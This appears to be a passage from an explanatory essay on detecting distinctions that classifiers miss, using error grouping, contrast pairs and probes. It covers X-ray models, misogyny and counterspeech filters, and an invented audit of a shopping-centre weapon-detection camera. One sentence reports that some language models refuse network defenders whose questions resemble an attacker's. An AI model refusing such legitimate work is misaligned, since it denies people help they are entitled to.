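Software can help find missing distinctions. The researchers also grouped the X-rays of collapsed lungs by how similar the model's representations of them were, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. In the high-error group, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated images with metal implants from those without.

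According to *HiBug2* (2025), later methods either group the errors and then describe what each group has in common, or tag each image with attributes and then look for combinations of tags with many errors.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on image collections with known hidden groups, such as land birds photographed over water. The table shows, for the ten most typical images in each method's best-matching group, the average share that belonged to the hidden group. K-means groups images by similarity alone, Domino also takes the model's errors into account, and CB-SLICE is the paper's own method.

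| Images | K-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on an unusual background | 9% | 62% | 83% |
| Faces with hair or make-up that misled the model | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 15% | 86% | 91% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 8% | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE works on models that first predict a list of named attributes and then choose a label from them. This gave it an important advantage in these tests, because the list included the attributes that defined the hidden groups, such as the background behind the bird. It is therefore good at identifying which known attribute causes errors, but it would do less well at finding a difference missing from the list.

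A person still has to interpret the groups. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of images to 15 students with machine learning experience and asked where the model was failing. The researchers then checked each answer on other images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points below normal. The answers were correct 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with a second method's groups and 35% with random collections of errors.

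A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups produced by the two methods, at least one student's description differed from the others. Users of these tools should therefore test each suspicion on new examples before acting on it.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) points out another weakness of grouping by the model's own representation. Training teaches a model to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, so its representation may have lost the difference that causes the errors. The paper instead groups X-rays by their balance of fine and coarse detail. Performance varied more between these groups than between random ones, sometimes by nearly twice as much. But nothing visible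 in the images fully explained the gaps, so a hospital would learn which X-rays the model handles less reliably, but not why.

None of these searches would separate the locksmith from the thief at the warehouse gate, because both labels count as correct. The owner would first have to record what each visitor turned out to be doing. The software could then search for groups in which the alarm was the wrong response even though the label was right.

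### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two test inputs that differ only in one detail that should change the response. Researchers usually give credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that gives the same answer to both inputs in every pair gets no credit, even though half its answers are correct.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built such a test for filters that detect misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence calls a woman a slur and the other says it is wrong to call her that. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of these sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs.

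The same work also shows how easily a test can include clues to its own answers. In an existing collection of comments, someone had replaced offensive words with placeholders. A rule that called every comment with a placeholder misogynistic scored 100%, so a perfect score didn't require recognizing misogyny. In the new test, the slur appears equally often in misogynistic and harmless sentences, so its presence alone doesn't indicate whether a sentence is misogynistic.

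Writing good pairs takes care because they have to isolate the right difference. IntentQA's contrast sets, for example, changed the answer choices but left the person's intention the same. Pairs also test only the differences someone has thought of.

For images, a computer can suggest pairs that nobody has thought of. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of pictures that look different to people but that CLIP, a model that links images to captions, represents almost identically. It kept pairs whose similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was above 0.95 in CLIP's representation and below 0.6 in that of DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. The researchers then inspected the pairs and wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed, such as whether a dog was facing left or right.

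People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. Most of the models tested in late 2023 got fewer than a quarter of the 150 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones on only two of nine kinds of detail. Retraining seems more promising, since *un²CLIP* reports that fine-tuning CLIP to keep more detail raised its average score on such pairs.

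This search needs a second model that can tell the pictures apart. If both models represent the locksmith and the thief in the same way, the search will never return them as a pair.

A looser test uses images that already exist. Kale and Bajwa replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the opposite diagnosis for the condition in question. Separately, they made small changes that should not matter, such as rotating the X-ray by up to two degrees. Their measure was:

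grounding = P(answer changes after the swap) − P(answer changes after the small edit)

Lingshu scored 0.46 and Qwen2.5-VL 0.08, so Qwen's answers depended much less on the diagnostic content of the image. But two patients differ in many ways besides the diagnosis, so unlike with a true contrast pair, a changed answer does not show which difference caused it.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's representation to test whether the representation still contains a distinction between two groups. If the probe can separate the groups, the information is still present at that point in the model's processing. Probing requires access to the model's internals and examples already labelled with the distinction.

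Kale and Bajwa used probes to examine the two models that had missed every collapsed lung. The models also missed all 432 cases in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapse. Yet probes trained on the two models' representations reached AUCs of 0.75 and 0.72 on those images, and the same kind of probe reached 0.85 on Lingshu. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two models represent the condition, though more weakly than Lingshu does, and suppress it in their answers.

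A probe can succeed by detecting something other than its target. In the first collection of X-rays, many of the patients with collapsed lungs had chest drains. When those patients were excluded, Lingshu's probe score fell from 0.79 to 0.60 and the scores for both failing models fell below 0.5, though only 92 drain-free cases remained. Kale and Bajwa treat the second collection as decisive because a radiologist confirmed each collapse. But an outline of a collapsed lung does not rule out a drain in the same X-ray, so drains may have helped the probes there too.

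A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about, and tested six models on 83 cases where this barely affected one model's output. Probes on the models' image encoders could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the blurring changed the models' top answer in only 2% to 11% of cases.

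This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Zhang chose the cases because one model had hardly responded to the blur. Noticing that a picture is blurred is also easier than reading the detail that answers the question.

Other studies have probed models for the relevant detail itself. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models on charts. Probes could recover the position of every data point perfectly from the image encoder, but less accurately from the language model that produces the answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the evidence for a correct answer was readable in a model's middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. To confirm this, they swapped internal states between runs, and the answer changed only when they swapped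 states from the late layers.

A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone, because it may be in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect.

### Teaching filters to recognise counterspeech

*Counterspeech* is speech that opposes hateful or false claims, often by necessity repeating them. For example, someone may quote an antisemitic claim about greed to explain that it comes from a medieval stereotype. A filter that reacts to the quoted words will remove the reply along with the abuse. Similarly, some language models refuse to answer network defenders whose questions resemble an attacker's.

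Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether teaching a model the difference between using harmful language and mentioning it would help. They did this by prompting GPT-4 rather than retraining it. Their longer prompt explained the difference, stated that mentioning harmful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and instructed the model to reason step by step.

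| GPT-4's decisions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate speech | 8.89% | 1.55% |
| Hate speech correctly flagged | 80.00% | 77.61% |
| Counterspeech wrongly flagged as misinformation | 10.21% | 4.18% |
| Misinformation correctly flagged | 91.98% | 89.57% |

The prompt, which combined examples with an explanation, removed more than four-fifths of the wrongful hate-speech flags. The sample was probably small, since the published percentages would fit a fall from 23 mistakes to 4. Examples alone cut the rate of wrongful flags only to 5.02%, and the explanation alone only to 5.41%.

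There is also evidence that the missing distinction caused many of the errors. The researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether pieces of counterspeech used or mentioned harmful language. It wrongly flagged 15.78% of the texts for which it answered this question incorrectly, but only 4.54% of the others.

The repair is more worthwhile when counterspeech is more common. If a platform applied the filter to 1,000 comments containing hateful language, 900 of them hateful and 100 counterspeech, the new prompt would save about 7 pieces of counterspeech and let through about 22 more hateful comments. With 500 of each, it would save about 37 and let through 12 more. The two numbers are equal when roughly a quarter of the comments are counterspeech. A platform that thinks silencing a victim is worse than missing one more insult would accept the new prompt even if counterspeech were somewhat less common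 than that.

*When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) evaluated guardrails, the filters that screen a chatbot's input and output, mainly on whether they could tell use from mention. It used two collections with about 5,200 pairs of hate speech and replies.

Yadav and Bhardwaj's results suggest that the largest models can now classify clear cases correctly. A leading language model got every pair in their test right, though the sentences come from a small set of templates and real comments are messier. The best simple classifier no longer flagged any counterspeech, but it failed to flag 14 of the 72 sentences that used a slur against a woman. All of its mistakes were in the abusive half of the pairs, although Yadav and Bhardwaj describe them as mislabelled counterspeech pairs. A platform that checked only for wrongly removed counterspeech would have found no errors.

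### An audit of "person with weapon"

The same methods can be combined to audit a camera system. Suppose a shopping centre is considering software that calls armed police and locks the shop doors whenever it applies its one relevant label, "person with weapon". The centre first runs the software for three months without connecting it to the police or the doors. The software produces 400 alerts (all figures here are invented), and staff record what each person turned out to be doing.

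The manager begins by asking guards, police officers and shopkeepers which facts about an armed person would change their response. They name three:

- whether a gun is in its holster or raised
- whether someone in police uniform is really an officer on duty
- whether a person holding a knife is the attacker or has just taken it from him.

A search through the 400 alerts also finds 90 for customers carrying new kitchen knives in clear packaging. The search found this group only because staff had recorded that the customers were harmless, since "person with weapon" is arguably a correct label for someone carrying a carving knife.

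Volunteers then film 200 contrast pairs for each difference. Both halves of a pair show the same people in the same clothes and places, and they take turns playing each role, so a model cannot succeed by recognising a face or a jacket. The software labels nearly everyone "person with weapon", so the response is wrong for one half of almost every pair.

Two more tests help to show where the difference is lost. In both, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. First, people who don't know the answers watch the recordings and try to tell which half is which. If they can't, the camera probably did not capture the difference. The centre also asks the vendor to train a probe on the software's representation of some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If people can tell the halves apart but the probe can't, the representation has probably lost the difference. If both can, the label set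 is leaving it out.

| Difference | People correct | Probe correct | Probable place of loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun holstered or raised | 97% | 93% | Label set | New label, "weapon raised" |
| Kitchen knife packaged or loose in the hand | 96% | 56% | Representation | Referral to a guard until retraining succeeds |
| Officer on duty or impostor in uniform | 52% | 51% | Sensor | New sensor, a receiver for signals from police radios |
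| Attacker or person who has just disarmed him | 54% from one frame, 89% from the previous 30 seconds | 53% | Input to the software, which uses single frames | Referral to a guard, with the earlier video |

To use the new label, the manager has the system send every alert to a guard, with raised weapons first. If no guard answers a raised-weapon alert within 20 seconds, the system marks it as unchecked and sends it to the police. The centre then runs the contrast pairs again, this time scoring the response as well as the label.

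Referral is practical here because 400 alerts in three months is only four or five a day, so a guard can spend several minutes on most of them. If the guard room were often empty, nobody would watch the earlier video or check for packaging, and it would be better not to deploy the system.

The manager has to decide separately whether alerts should lock the doors. At the trial's rate, there would be 32,000 alerts in 20 years. If there is one real attack in that time, and one false locking in 1,000 injures somebody in the crush, the locks would injure about 32 people for each attack. Locking the doors only for raised weapons might cut the number of lockings by 99%, which would reduce the injuries to about one every 60 years. But the doors could still trap shoppers inside with an attacker, and none of the new labels would prevent that, so the manager leaves the locks disconnected.

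### How the finer label can fail

The new label may work less well in practice than in the test, partly because the software has few real examples to learn from. During the trial, the cameras recorded only six people with a raised weapon, and all six were children with toy guns. The vendor therefore has to train the software mostly on staged recordings.

Suppose it then detects all 20 raised guns in a final test. A system that misses 14% of raised guns would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with missing about one raised gun in seven. To lower that possible miss rate to 1%, the centre would need about 300 detections without a miss, and those would still come from staged tests.

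Annotators may also disagree about what the label means. One might call a rifle "raised" when it hangs from a strap with the owner's hand on the grip, while another might not. Gligorić and colleagues raise a similar concern about counterspeech, where annotators with different backgrounds may not agree on how to treat quoted abuse.

If three annotators split two to one on 150 of 1,000 recordings, a majority vote turns all 150 into definite answers. Keeping "unclear" as a label and sending those cases to the guard would be better. A stricter definition, such as "muzzle above the waist", would increase agreement but leave out a gun fired from the hip.

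Finally, people can exploit a finer label once they know about it. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their repair could let harmful content through if its author presents it as counterspeech. At the shopping centre, an attacker could keep his gun low until the last moment to avoid the faster response, or steal a police radio and wear a uniform.

The centre can limit the damage by never treating a reassuring label as proof that someone is harmless. An alert about a lowered gun still goes to the guard, but with lower priority. When the receiver picks up a police radio, the guard calls the police control room to confirm that it has an officer at the centre before dismissing the alert.
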